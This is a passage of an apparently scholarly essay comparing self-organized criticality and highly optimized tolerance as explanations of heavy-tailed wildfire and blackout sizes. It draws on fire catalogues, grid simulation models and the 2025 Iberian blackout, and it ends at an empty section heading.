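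A reliably estimated exponent $\alpha$ above 1 rules out the simple critical cascade. But ruling out this version of SOC does not establish HOT, because other mechanisms require neither a critical point nor a designer.

Suppose that a loss starts at size $l_0$ and grows exponentially at rate $\mu$ until something stops it. Suppose also that the chance of stopping per unit of time is a constant, $\nu$, however large the loss has become. The loss needs a time of $\ln(l/l_0)/\mu$ to reach size $l$, and the chance that it is still growing after a time $t$ is $e^{-\nu t}$. Putting the two together gives

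$$P(L \ge l) = e^{-\nu \ln(l/l_0)/\mu} = \left(\frac{l}{l_0}\right)^{-\nu/\mu}$$

The tail exponent is $\alpha = \nu/\mu$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which responders stop losses and $\mu$ is the rate at which losses grow. If losses double every hour and responders take two hours on average to stop them, $\alpha$ is 0.72 and about 1 loss in 150 grows a thousandfold. If responders take only one hour on average, $\alpha$ is 1.44 and about 1 loss in 21,000 grows that much. Faster response therefore makes the tail thinner, a remedy that appears in neither column of the table of contrasts. If losses grow at twice the rate at which responders stop them, $\alpha$ is again 1/2.

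Newman credits this mechanism to Reed and Hughes, who suggested it for incomes and city sizes. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) names several precursors, the earliest from 1925, and describes a version with randomly fluctuating growth that still produces a power law.

The growth must be exponential to produce a power law. If a fire front advances at constant speed, the burnt area grows as the square of time, and a constant chance of stopping per unit time then gives a stretched exponential distribution of fire sizes. That distribution fits Clauset and colleagues' fire record better than a pure power law does. This doesn't show that fires work this way, because we can't tell from the record how any fire grew or stopped.

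Researchers can sometimes check the steps of a proposed mechanism separately. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) describes a study of YouTube videos, whose view counts have a heavy tail. One proposed explanation was that videos gain views in proportion to the views they already have. The data did show proportional growth, but the fluctuations around it were also heavy-tailed, so proportional growth did not fully explain the tail in view counts.

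A heavy tail in loss data can also come from the size of whatever the failure hits. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) attributes the power law in blackout sizes to the power law in city sizes. When a grid splits, the number of people without power depends mostly on the largest city in the affected part, because one very large value dominates a sum of heavy-tailed ones. In the paper's simulations, the heavy tail disappeared when realistic city sizes were replaced with evenly distributed ones. A simple check would be to divide each loss by the amount exposed to it. If the tail came only from exposure, these ratios should have no heavy tail.

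### Tests that change or inspect the system

Several mechanisms can produce the same loss curve, so an investigator learns more by disturbing the system, or a good simulation of it, than by estimating the curve's exponent more precisely. Carlson and Doyle's test is to make a small change and watch for a radical effect.

The simplest test is to move the sparks and see whether losses grow, as they should in a HOT system but not in a critical one. Losses must be compared soon after the move, before anyone rebuilds the barriers. A clear increase would be good evidence that someone had fitted the protection to the old pattern of sparks. No change would be harder to interpret, because a forest with many owners can also withstand displaced lightning, and in the stopped-growth model the starting place matters only if growth or response differs from place to place.

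A second test keeps the density fixed and rearranges the barriers. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* points out that random rewiring destroys HOT configurations unless their designers made resistance to rewiring an explicit goal. The simplified 32 by 32 forest with two firebreaks has 64 empty squares and a yield of 0.89. Scattering those 64 squares at random joins nearly all the trees into a single cluster and lowers the yield to about 0.06.

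Shuffling a randomly planted forest at the critical density leaves it statistically the same. The self-organized forest should respond in the opposite way to the HOT forest. Its density of about 0.4 is too low for fire to cross a random forest, so shuffling would break up its dense patches and nearly eliminate large fires. The effect of shuffling therefore distinguishes three cases that may have similar loss records. Engineers can't shuffle a real power grid, but they can shuffle a detailed model of one while keeping the number and capacity of its lines the same.

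A less drastic test is to inspect the structure. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* compares firebreaks with random placement by dividing the share of sparks that hit them by the share of land they cover. In the simplified forest, 27% of the sparks hit firebreaks that cover 6% of the land, so the ratio is more than 4. A high ratio suggests optimization only if the firebreaks were there before the fires, since frequent burning also leaves bare ground where sparks are common. A ratio near 1 does not rule out optimization, because forests optimized by many separate owners also have a ratio near 1.

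Inspection also requires someone who knows the system well. Carlson and Doyle warn that good design tends to make a complicated system behave simply, so outsiders underestimate how much of the behaviour depends on the design.

Finally, an investigator can track density or load over time to see whether a thinned forest or a network with a reduced load drifts back to its old level, as SOC implies. The measurements have to be local, because the overall density of a large self-organized forest hardly changes even as individual patches go from bare to dense and back.

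To distinguish self-organized criticality from highly optimized tolerance (HOT), an investigator has to measure how failures spread once the system has returned to its old density after a disturbance. The return itself fits both explanations, because a planner who had found the density with the best yield would also restore it. In a system at the critical point, each failure should cause about one more on average, wherever the disturbance began. In a HOT system, failures should stop quickly where disturbances are common and spread much further where they are rare.

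## Wildfires as the test case

Both theories use a forest on a grid as their standard model, so records of real fires are an obvious way to compare them. In *Forest fires*, Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (1998) argued for SOC. They found that burned areas follow power laws over many orders of magnitude, like the fires in a simple self-organized model. They concluded that one can estimate the risk of large fires from the record of small and medium ones, as seismologists do for earthquakes.

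The curves had similar shapes but different slopes. *Accounting for Extremes in Modeling the Size and Likelihood of Large Fires* (Asadian, Zaerpour and colleagues, 2026) reports density exponents of about 1.3 to 1.5 for real fires, so $\alpha$ was 0.3 to 0.5. The self-organized forest on a two-dimensional grid has an $\alpha$ of about 0.15. About 70% of the fires that reach 1 km² go on to reach 10 km² when $\alpha$ is 0.15, compared with 32% when it is 0.5.

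### Refitting the catalogues

Moritz and colleagues, who include Carlson and Doyle, went back to the same four catalogues:

- 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land, 1986–1995
- 120 of the largest fires in the western United States, 1150–1960, known from tree rings
- 164 fires in Alaska's boreal forests, 1990–1991
- 298 fires in the Australian Capital Territory, 1926–1991

They fitted the PLR model with an upper limit on fire size:

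$$P(L \ge l) = A\left[(C+l)^{-\alpha} - (C+l_{\max})^{-\alpha}\right], \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{d} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The curve flattens below the size $C$ and falls to zero at $l_{\max}$, while $A$ only sets the overall scale. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1/2 and only the two cutoffs adjusted, the formula fitted all four catalogues closely. A line with a slope of 0.15 was far too shallow to fit them.

Moritz and colleagues added a more complete record from Los Padres National Forest, 8,700 km² of mostly shrubland on the central Californian coast. It lists about 800 fires over 85 years. The 15 largest account for half of the burned area, and the largest 124 for 90%. They set the cutoffs at 0.1 and 1,000 km², near the smallest and largest fires in the record. With these cutoffs, we can calculate what the formula implies for each exponent, counting fires of at least 0.1 km².

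| | Los Padres record | Formula, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Formula, $\alpha = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median fire | 0.8 km² | 0.7 km² | 3.8 km² |
| Mean fire | 12 km² | 14 km² | 68 km² |
| Share of burned area in the largest 15 of 800 | 50% | 58% | 24% |

The value of 1/2 does well here, and 0.15 does badly.

The upper limit also helps explain why published exponents for fires disagree so much. With the Los Padres cutoffs and $\alpha = 0.5$, the slope of the curve is 0.51 between 1 and 10 km², 0.62 between 10 and 100 km², and 1.03 between 100 and 500 km². An analyst who fits only the largest fires will get a steeper power law, which may partly explain why Clauset and colleagues found 1.2 for the 521 largest fires on US federal land.

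A pure power law fitted around 1 km² would overstate the frequency of fires above 500 km² about threefold, which undermines the 1998 advice to estimate the risk of large fires from the frequency of smaller ones. Moritz and colleagues warn against such extrapolation, partly because small and large fires can have very different causes. In Los Padres, large fires coincide with Santa Ana winds, when humidity often drops below 5%.

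### A simulation with no optimizer

A good fit to the PLR formula doesn't show that anything was optimized, so Moritz and colleagues used HFire, a detailed fire simulator. It divides the Santa Monica Mountains, about 900 km² of rugged shrubland in southern California, into cells 100 metres wide.

1. Fires start at random places, eight times a year on average.
2. Standard equations give the speed at which fire spreads from cell to cell, depending on vegetation, slope, humidity and wind.
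3. Where the speed drops below about 120 metres an hour, the fire goes out. This stands in for both firefighters and natural causes.
4. Burned cells regrow through the stages typical of their plants.
5. Four times a year on average, Santa Ana conditions set in for four days.

Over 500 simulated years, the distribution of fire sizes matched the Los Padres record almost perfectly, except for the two largest fires. (The largest fire in Los Padres was about as big as the whole simulated region.)

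Moritz and colleagues take this as support for HOT. HFire starts from maps of real vegetation, and they work from the hypothesis that ecological feedbacks have fitted that vegetation to the local pattern of fire. But sparks in HFire are equally likely everywhere, so the vegetation has no uneven pattern of sparks to fit, whereas the cells of the HOT forest do.

The weather does vary. Santa Ana conditions occur on about 16 days a year, or 4% of the time, and the largest simulated fires at least partly coincide with them. So a landscape that stops most fires in ordinary weather fails in rare weather, which fits the description "robust yet fragile". But HFire does not divide a budget of barriers between calm and windy days, since the same ridges and young shrubs are the barriers on both.

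They also changed the vegetation. When a non-native grass took over in the first years after each fire, fires spread more easily and created more grass, until most fires burned nearly the entire landscape. The power law became shallower, with too many large fires. Carlson and Doyle had said to look for such drastic responses, but any forest in which fire barely fails to spread will burn from end to end if its fuel becomes more flammable, whether or not anyone designed its layout. Shuffling the existing vegetation while keeping the amount of each kind the same would be a sharper test.

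### What "optimized" means without a designer

In a managed forest, the word has a plain meaning because people decide where to cut firebreaks and send crews. For wild landscapes, Moritz and colleagues prefer "organization", and write that evidence of it "does not imply a designer". They imagine that ecosystems tend towards high growth, limited by the fires that too much fuel would bring. But they admit that they know of no selection acting on whole ecosystems, and that the "resources" of the PLR model have no clear counterpart in a natural landscape. Natural selection on individual plants could even work the other way, because some plants may benefit from being more flammable.

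They go further and say that optimization is not essential for HOT to apply. But without optimization they lose the derivation of the exponent 1/2, which needs both the minimization and the budget. That leaves the looser idea that a persistent system copes best with the conditions it meets most often, which is plausible for shrubland but compatible with many exponents.

Even with full optimization, the exponent HOT predicts depends on the version of the model. The continuum model gives 3/2 for a two-dimensional forest, so the fire catalogues contradict it as clearly as they agree with the version that gives 1/2.

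### The same exponent from a nearly critical fire

Carlson has since helped develop a model that gives an $\alpha$ of 1/2 without optimization. *Birth-death-suppression Markov process and wildfires* (Hulsey, Alderson and Carlson, 2023) describes a fire only by the number of land parcels burning, not their locations. Each burning parcel ignites new ones at a rate $\beta$ and burns out at a rate of 1. Firefighters put out parcels at a total rate $\gamma$, however many are burning. With $\gamma = 2$, they put out two parcels in the average time that one takes to burn out by itself.

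The critical point is $\beta = 1$, where burning parcels ignite others as fast as they burn out. For a fire that starts with one parcel, Hulsey, Alderson and Carlson (2024), in *Forecasting and decisions in the birth-death-suppression Markov model for wildfires*, give the chance that it burns at least $J$ parcels in total. For large $J$ it is

$$P(F \ge J) \approx \frac{\Gamma(1+\gamma/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,J^{-(1+\gamma)/2}, \qquad \text{so} \quad \alpha = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

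($\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.)

| Suppression $\gamma$ | $\alpha$ | Chance of burning 1,000 parcels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 in 56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 3/2 | 1 in 56,000 |

A fixed firefighting effort makes the power law steeper because it reduces the chance of each further doubling by the same factor at every fire size. Two parcels hardly matter to a fire with a thousand burning, but a bigger fire also goes through many more ups and downs before it doubles. The small disadvantage adds up over all of them, so the two effects cancel.

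This model gives the PLR exponent when nobody fights the fire and the continuum exponent when $\gamma = 2$. A nearly critical fire can therefore produce both values that HOT theorists derived from the best placement of barriers. Hulsey and colleagues mention HOT as one of several mechanisms that could explain such distributions.

The model doesn't support SOC either, because nothing in it brings $\beta$ to 1 or holds it there. To represent a windstorm, Hulsey and colleagues raise $\beta$ above 1 for a while and then lower it again. They built the model to study when to send and withdraw crews, and they chose values of $\beta$ close to 1 because those match the recorded fire sizes. Firefighting complicates that match. People fought many of the recorded fires, so at $\beta = 1$ the exponent should be above 1/2. Values of $\beta$ slightly above 1 might compensate, but then the model would be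 using two adjustable numbers to fit one exponent.

SOC's prediction has become adjustable too. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* uses a newer version of the theory, in which avalanches spread by diffusion and have a fractal shape. It predicts an $\alpha$ of 0.80 for the size of three-dimensional avalanches and lists forest fires among the theory's successes. In two dimensions, which seems more natural for burned area, the same formula gives 0.67. The paper also estimates that published exponents are typically off by about 0.3, far more than their stated errors usually suggest, which would make 0.5 and 0.8 barely distinguishable.

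### Whether power laws still fit

Larger data sets have confirmed the heavy tail. *Semi-parametric bulk and tail regression using spline-based neural networks* (2025) fitted extreme-value distributions to US burned areas and found a heavy tail in the vast majority of fits. The evidence for a pure power law is weaker. Malamud and colleagues found power laws in a study of more than 88,000 US fires from 1970 to 2000, with relatively more large fires in the west than in the east, Scientific American reported. But more recent studies have mostly found a better fit with distributions that curve on a log-log plot, where a pure power law is a straight line.

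Tozar and Topuz (2026), in *Global wildfire dynamics in the Anthropocene*, used satellite records of California, Greece, Portugal and central Siberia from 2001 to 2023. The lognormal fit the data better than the power law in all 81 combinations of region and year that had enough large fires to test. The fitted power laws had an average $\alpha$ of 0.73. When extrapolated to the scale of a continent, the power law overestimated the total burned area about eightfold compared to a lognormal with a physical limit.

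That is strong evidence against extrapolating a straight line, but weaker evidence against SOC or HOT. Both theories predict that the curve bends near the largest possible fire, and the formula Moritz and colleagues fitted bends too. A fairer comparison would include a power law with an upper limit.

The shape of the curve also depends on the instrument. *Nationwide monthly burned area monitoring in Indonesia using Sentinel-2* compares detailed satellite maps with the coarser product that Tozar and Topuz used. The detailed maps gave a pattern close to a power law, while the coarser product gave an irregular pattern and missed many small fires.

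Asadian and colleagues examined 30,331 large US fires from 1984 to 2024 and found no single distribution that best fit their sizes. For the extreme tail, the lognormal and a form of power law fit about equally well across 105 ecological regions, while the Weibull distribution, a family that includes the stretched exponential, fit best across ten larger administrative regions. Estimates of the probability of an extreme fire from curves fitted to ordinary large fires could be off by a factor of up to a thousand.

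In their data, the largest 1% of fires burned 28.1% of the total area, and the 41 most extreme burned 8.3%. Newman's formula for the share of the total due to the largest losses gives an $\alpha$ of about 1.4 for the top 1% and about 1.6 for the 41 fires. A pure power law would give the same value for both, so this tail gets steeper among the most extreme fires.

### Wind, terrain and merging fires

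Some of the variation in fire size comes from conditions that neither lattice model includes. *FireGen* (Hineman, Kleiber and colleagues, 2026) models fire sizes in northern California with a lognormal distribution whose parameters depend on the region and on how dry the air is. In the simulations of Mediterranean fires in *Statistical dynamics of wildfire burned area from cellular-automata simulators* (Sahila, Canfora and colleagues, 2026), stronger winds and steeper slopes increase both the average burned area and how much it varies.

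Australia provides a direct test of whether forests stay near a critical point. Nicoletti, Saravia and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of scale-free fires in Australia*, used monthly satellite images of its eastern and south-eastern forests from 2000 to 2020. They repeatedly merged each block of four pixels into one, counting the new pixel as burned if most of the block had burned. At a critical point, the distribution of fire sizes should keep its form as the images get coarser. It did so with a consistent exponent only in the disastrous 2019–2020 season, which followed the hottest and driest year on record.

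One explanation is that a more arid climate pushed the forests to a critical point. Self-organized criticality implies that they should already have been near it. One season is limited evidence, but it suggests that weather, rather than self-organization, brings forests to that point.

Wind also makes barriers less reliable. Hébert-Dufresne, Kumar and Redner (2026), in *Intermittency in Wind-Driven Fires*, study a row of trees in which a fire gains one unit of intensity for each tree it burns and loses one for each empty site it jumps. A fire with an intensity of 50 crosses a gap of 20 sites and arrives with 30, while a fire with an intensity of 15 stops. When lightning is rare, every fire burns every tree. At intermediate lightning rates, fires cluster around several typical sizes, and only the gaps between trees follow a power law. The model is one-dimensional, so it is weak evidence about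 real exponents, but it is a problem for both theories. A simple change to the SOC model removes the power law in fire sizes, and a firebreak wide enough for common fires may be useless against a large one.

In *Topographic Disorder, Wind Coupling, and Directional Fire Spread*, Florez, Suárez Morell and colleagues (2026) still found a sharp threshold for large fires on a two-dimensional grid with hills. Its position depends on slope, roughness and wind. Rough ground stops fires because they spread poorly downhill and stall on the hilltops. The exponents near the threshold were the same for smooth and rough terrain, but they matched neither ordinary nor directed percolation. Real hills and wind may therefore change how fires scale near the threshold as well as where the threshold lies.

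In SOC, HOT and the model of burning parcels, each fire usually has a single origin. Scholten, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-ignition fire complexes drive extreme fire years and impacts*, tracked fires larger than 4 km² from 2012 to 2023. In California, 7% of these fires formed when separate ignitions merged, but they accounted for 31% of the burned area. In the Arctic and boreal region, such fires made up 13% of the total and 59% of the area. California's largest recorded fire, the August Complex of 2020, had ten starting points. Dry thunderstorms can start hundreds of fires within days, leaving fewer firefighters available for each one.

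Fire records don't support the simplest alternative either, in which losses grow exponentially until something stops them. *Models of Wildland Fire and Ember Spread* (2026) examines 22 western US fires with enough measurements to show a trend. The burned area grew in proportion to time in 15 fires and to the square of time in the other seven.

### Burned area and the losses people try to prevent

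Wildfires are stronger evidence against the original SOC forest-fire model than for HOT. The model's exponent of 0.15 does not match the fire catalogues, and the Australian record shows little sign that forests return to a critical point by themselves. HOT better describes when disasters happen, since the largest fires often need rare weather. But its distinctive claim is about how protection is allocated, and fire sizes alone cannot confirm that.

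Burned area may not even be the right measure of loss. Florez and colleagues note that the fire near Valparaíso in February 2024 killed more than 130 people although it burned only about 7,000 hectares, while Chile's 2017 fires burned more than 580,000. In 2025, according to Wyoming Public Media's *How much does wildfire size matter?* (2026), the burned area worldwide was the second lowest in about 25 years of satellite records, yet losses of lives and property reached historic highs. A planner who wants to protect people and houses will let some remote fires burn, and may accept a very large burned area as a result.

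## Blackouts as engineered optimum or drift to a critical point

The most developed theory of blackout sizes derives from SOC, although HOT should suit blackouts better than it suits wild shrubland, because engineers planned nearly every line and switch in a power grid. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras, Vickie Lynch and David Newman argue that growing demand pushes a grid towards a critical point, and that engineers push it away from that point each time it fails.

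### The blackout records

*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) examined 427 blackouts in the North American transmission system from 1984 to 1998, about one every 13 days. The record omits small events because companies had to report only outages above certain thresholds, such as 50,000 customers without power for an hour. The number of customers affected, the power lost and the energy not delivered all had heavy tails.

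Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, compare this record with those of four other countries. They list density exponents from about 1.3 to 2.0, so $\alpha$ ranges from about 0.3 to 1.0.

| Grid | Measure of size | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Various | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Sweden | Energy | 0.6 |
| Norway | Power | 0.7 |
| New Zealand | Energy | 0.6 |
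| China | Energy | 0.8 |
| China | Power | 0.9 |

The exponent determines whether large or small blackouts do more total damage. If cost is proportional to size, the blackouts in one tenfold range of sizes cost, in total, $10^{1-\alpha}$ times as much as those in the next smaller range. This factor is 2.5 at $\alpha = 0.6$, 1 at $\alpha = 1$, and 0.5 at $\alpha = 1.3$.

The early North American record is too small to settle the matter, and Clauset and colleagues found the same for a similar record. Nesti and colleagues analyzed 1,341 US outages from 2002 to 2018 and estimated $\alpha = 1.31 \pm 0.08$ from the 448 that affected at least about 140,000 customers. They argue that estimates below 1 come from fitting the whole record instead of its tail. If they are right, the average blackout size is finite, and the number of customers affected does not follow the simplest model of a critical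 cascade, in which $\alpha$ is 1/2.

Carreras and colleagues also looked for memory, or long-term correlation, in the blackout record. The Hurst exponent, which measures it, is 0.5 for independent events and higher if large values tend to follow large ones. It was about 0.6 for blackouts, and the underlying curve closely matched that of a simulated sandpile. This is modest support for SOC, because the longest time lag they fitted was 3,000 days, more than half the length of the record, and any slow change in the condition of the grid could produce some memory.

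### Growth and repair in the OPA model

The OPA model, which Dobson's group developed, simulates a grid day by day over many decades.

1. Each day, every line has a small chance of failing.
2. If a line fails, the program redistributes generation and cuts off customers only where it cannot avoid doing so.
3. Any line that becomes overloaded may fail too, with a fixed probability. The program then returns to step 2, until no more lines fail.
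4. After a blackout, engineers slightly raise the limits of the lines involved.
5. Demand grows by about 2% a year, and new generation follows when spare capacity runs low.

Blackouts are rare in a lightly loaded grid, so few lines get upgraded and growing demand reduces the margins. When the grid is heavily loaded, frequent blackouts lead to upgrades that outpace demand. In one run, the average line settled at about 70% of its limit.

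In *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues set each upgrade at 7%, enough for 3.4 years of demand growth. The average line must therefore take part in a blackout about once every 3.4 years for its limit to keep pace with demand. (Real lines need not fail this often, because utilities also respond to near misses and simulated failures.) As in the forest-fire model, this balance between upgrades and growth holds in any steady state, whether or not the grid is critical. It determines how often lines take part in blackouts, but not whether the blackouts are large or small.

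A simpler model from the same group shows why there is a critical load. It has 1,000 components, each of which fails if its load exceeds 1. Their loads are spread evenly between a minimum and 1, and each failure adds 0.0004 to the load of every component. If the minimum is 0.6, the 1,000 components are spread over a range of 0.4, so each failure pushes one more component over the limit on average, giving a branching ratio of 1.

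| Average load | Branching ratio | Chance that nothing fails | Large failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | Exponentially rare |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | Power law, $\alpha \approx 0.4$ |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | All 1,000 components fail 80% of the time |

OPA also has a critical load, above which the average blackout size rises sharply. On an artificial grid with 382 nodes, blackout sizes had an $\alpha$ of about 0.6. Carreras and colleagues show that the number of failed lines in such simulations has a much heavier tail than it would if lines failed independently. But the power law does not appear under every setting. Dobson and colleagues obtain it when the growth of generation is suitably coordinated with demand and line upgrades, which is a mild form of tuning.

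The most demanding comparison with real data used three maps of the western North American grid. Carreras and colleagues adjusted OPA on a map with 1,553 nodes until its results matched the recorded blackout sizes, the number of failed lines and the rate at which failures spread. The line data came from a single utility, which they had to assume was typical. The same settings, scaled to the number of lines, also worked on a map with 2,504 nodes but failed badly on one with 19,402.

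On the largest map, 56% of the lines are branches at the edges of the grid, where power has only one route, compared with 11% on the smallest map. When Carreras and colleagues trimmed the branches, OPA's original settings worked again. When they kept the branches, they made an overloaded branch line a tenth as likely to fail, and OPA then matched the records. They can justify the change because losing a branch line always cuts off customers and so always triggers an upgrade, but they chose its size to fit the data. The trimmed maps are better evidence for the model because they needed no adjustment.

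### Planning against a list of failures

Dobson and colleagues' own account of how engineers plan a grid fits HOT well. Planners list likely and serious failures and keep enough margin to survive them. The common N-1 rule requires a grid to keep working after losing any single component. Large blackouts tend to come from rare or unforeseen combinations of failures, because planners have already dealt with the likely ones.

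*An Application of the Highly Optimized Tolerance Model to Electrical Blackouts* (Stubna and Fowler, 2003) compared HOT with 15 years of outages in the western United States. Stubna and Fowler assumed that failures spread along a line and that engineers place limited barriers to minimize the average loss. In the PLR model this means $d = 1$, and so $\alpha = 1$. Dobson and colleagues report that two adjustable parameters were enough to fit both the power lost and the number of customers affected, and that the fit improved when Stubna and Fowler allowed for engineers misallocating some of the protection.

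An $\alpha$ of 1 agrees with one of the North American estimates for power lost, but the reasoning behind it is weak. When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines, some of them far away, so it is unclear what counts as a barrier or why failures should spread in one dimension. Stubna and Fowler themselves found it difficult to determine how protection scales with event size.

Weather triggered 212 of the 427 blackouts in the North American record, which allows a rough test of how engineers allocate protection. Planners know storms will come, so under HOT, weather-related blackouts might be smaller than the rest. Carreras and colleagues found that excluding them did not noticeably change the distribution of blackout sizes. That fits SOC, in which a blackout's size hardly depends on its trigger. But "weather" includes both ordinary lightning, for which HOT predicts smaller blackouts, and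 rare ice storms, for which it predicts larger ones.

### A tail inherited from cities

The explanation that Nesti and colleagues offer needs neither a critical point nor an optimum. In their model, one city has a demand $y$ that dwarfs all others, and power stations at all $n$ nodes of the grid help to supply it. If line failures leave the city connected to only $k$ nodes, it loses the power that the rest were sending. The size of the blackout is

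$$S = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)y$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of their emergency limits to which operators may load the lines. Each blackout is thus a fraction of the largest city, and blackout sizes inherit the exponent of city sizes. For US cities Nesti and colleagues find $\alpha = 1.37 \pm 0.08$, close to their 1.31 for blackouts.

In this model, stronger lines help only a little. Under the formula, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.7 makes very large blackouts about 29% rarer if the grid still splits in the same places, but does not change the exponent. Nesti and colleagues suggest that local generation and storage, which help customers get through a blackout, may be a better investment.

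Two similar exponents are weak evidence of a shared cause. A test on a model of the German grid could not reproduce the power law, because the grid has fewer than 600 nodes and the method needs about 10,000. At least 90% of the simulated blackouts in that test involved a single split, whereas a branching process grows through many small steps.

Twenty years of North American records suggest that the number of failed lines has a heavy tail, which city sizes also cannot explain. The explanations may therefore be complementary, with cascades determining how much of the grid fails and city sizes determining how many people are affected.

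### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Shortly after 12:30 p.m. on 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their entire mainland electricity supply in about 90 seconds. Digital Substation puts the loss at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published the official investigation by a panel of 49 experts as *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The panel found no single cause, but the failure spread through excessive voltage, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe.

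Lightly loaded lines raise voltage. Operators hold it down with equipment that absorbs reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth in each cycle without doing any work. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When such a plant shut down, the grid lost this absorption and the lines carried less power, both of which raised the voltage.

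The trouble began when power oscillated across the grid at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Operators damped the oscillations with standard measures that also raised the voltage. At 12:32:57, high voltage caused a transformer near Granada to disconnect, cutting off 355 MW of generation. About twenty seconds later, plants producing 727 MW shut down, followed by others producing 928 MW. Each loss raised the voltage further, and several of the grid's protections made the problem worse.

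| Protection | Purpose | Effect on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting lines and cutting exports | Damp oscillations | Damped them, but raised the voltage |
| Disconnecting plants at high voltage | Protect equipment | Removed plants that were absorbing reactive power |
| Automatically cutting off customers | Restore balance when generation falls short | Removed loads that were holding the voltage down |

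Bialek (2026) adds in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that the grid would have collapsed even if operators had blocked the automatic cuts to customers. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that engineers had designed these defences mainly for shortages of generation, which lower the grid's frequency. The defences worked as designed but could not stop a cascade driven by voltage.

By most measures that planners watched, the grid was not close to its limits. Digital Substation reports that the grid met the N-1 rule that morning. Voltages were within the permitted range before the first plants shut down, and the grid had enough inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to sudden changes in frequency.

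The margin for high voltage was much thinner. Spain allowed its 400 kV lines to reach 435 kV, while the usual European limit is 420 kV. Some generators only had to stay connected up to 435 kV, so they could disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach. Others were set to disconnect even sooner. ENTSO-E found that Spain was using only about 58% of the capacity of its shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand and ran out of time.

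OPA could not have produced this blackout, because it assumes the same voltage everywhere and its cascades begin when lines carry too much power, whereas Spain's lines were carrying too little. The wider idea behind SOC, that slow growth uses up a margin, fits better. Bialek thinks Spain focused on adding renewable generation and paid less attention to adapting how it controlled the grid. But in SOC, repeated failures also restore the margin. No European blackout of this kind had happened before, so past blackouts could not have held the voltage margin near a critical value. A 2024 incident in southeastern Europe had similar causes and led to recommendations on voltage, but one incident does not provide the steady feedback that SOC requires.

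"Robust yet fragile" describes the Iberian grid well, because defences against familiar disturbances helped an unfamiliar one spread. Design details also mattered, contrary to what SOC suggests. Portugal faced similar conditions but required all except the smallest renewable plants to help control voltage, and it had no voltage problem until the collapse of Spain's grid brought down its own.

The claim that the grid was optimized is harder to defend. Spain's renewable plants were capable of controlling voltage, and UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the grid operator had already identified the gap and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. Conventional power stations faced no penalty for absorbing less reactive power than they should have. A planner minimizing the expected loss would have used such cheap protection. The Spanish grid looks more like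 the forest with many owners, where those who control the barriers bear only part of the loss.

The city-size explanation adds little here, because every customer on the mainland lost power and the blackout was as large as the two national grids. It stopped at the French border because automatic protection cut the lines there, much as a firebreak stops a fire.

### Whether engineers optimize or restore the balance

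Engineers responded to the Iberian blackout much as they do in OPA, by strengthening what had failed. Spain changed its rules on 12 June 2025 to let renewable plants help control voltage, as pv Europe reports. But real engineers also prepare for failures that have not yet happened. The ENTSO-E panel addressed its recommendations to grids across Europe, most of which had not failed, and UKERC drew lessons for Britain.

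Such engineers optimize only in a limited way, but that is enough for HOT, whose planner also makes one small improvement at a time. Engineers who reinforce whatever failed last will also end up with strong protection where failures are common and weak protection where they have never happened. OPA's upgrade rule should therefore produce something like a HOT allocation, even though nothing in the model minimizes a loss. The main difference is the total amount of protection, which is a fixed budget in HOT but depends on the balance between growing demand and upgrades in OPA.

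The two theories may therefore describe the same grid over different periods. If the initial failures moved to lines that had rarely failed before, a grid in the OPA model would probably have larger blackouts for a while, as HOT predicts. After years of upgrades, it should return to its old distribution of blackout sizes, as SOC predicts. One could test this by moving the initial failures in the simulation.

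Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that whether real grids reach this balance is an open question. The mechanism depends on steady growth in demand, and they accept that drastic energy saving or widespread local generation could suspend it. If demand on a transmission grid stopped growing while engineers kept upgrading it, OPA implies that margins would widen and blackouts would become rarer. While demand keeps growing, it uses up the added margin. In some of the group's simulations, preventing small blackouts eventually made large ones more frequent.

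## Whether suppressing small failures makes large ones more likely

Suppressing small failures looks like an obvious gain in safety, but it could make large ones more likely in at least four ways.

1. Stress accumulates. A small fire burns fuel, and a small blackout prompts engineers to strengthen lines. If nothing fails, the fuel stays and the load keeps growing. This is the SOC mechanism.
2. Operators use the margin they have gained. They load a more reliable grid more heavily, or build houses in a valley with a good fire service. This fits either theory. In SOC the pressure to use the margin is part of the drift towards the critical point, and in HOT a planner knowingly trades the margin for yield.
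3. Resources move away from rare events. This is the HOT mechanism, and it needs a fixed budget, as in the three-category example, where better protection against the common loss made the rare one worse.
4. People stop learning from small failures. Neither theory covers this, since neither has anyone in it who forgets.

The third mechanism takes effect as soon as the planner moves the resources, and a larger budget can offset it. The first takes effect only after fuel or load has built up, and spending more on putting out small fires makes it worse.

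The claim is ambiguous because "more likely" can refer to the share of failures that are large or to how often large failures happen. Suppose a district has 100 fires a year, five of them large, and its crews learn to prevent 80 of the small ones. Large fires rise from 5% to 25% of all fires, but there are still five a year. Much of the evidence for the claim concerns the share of large failures, while most people who worry about it have their frequency in mind.

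### Firefighting and grid mitigation in simulations

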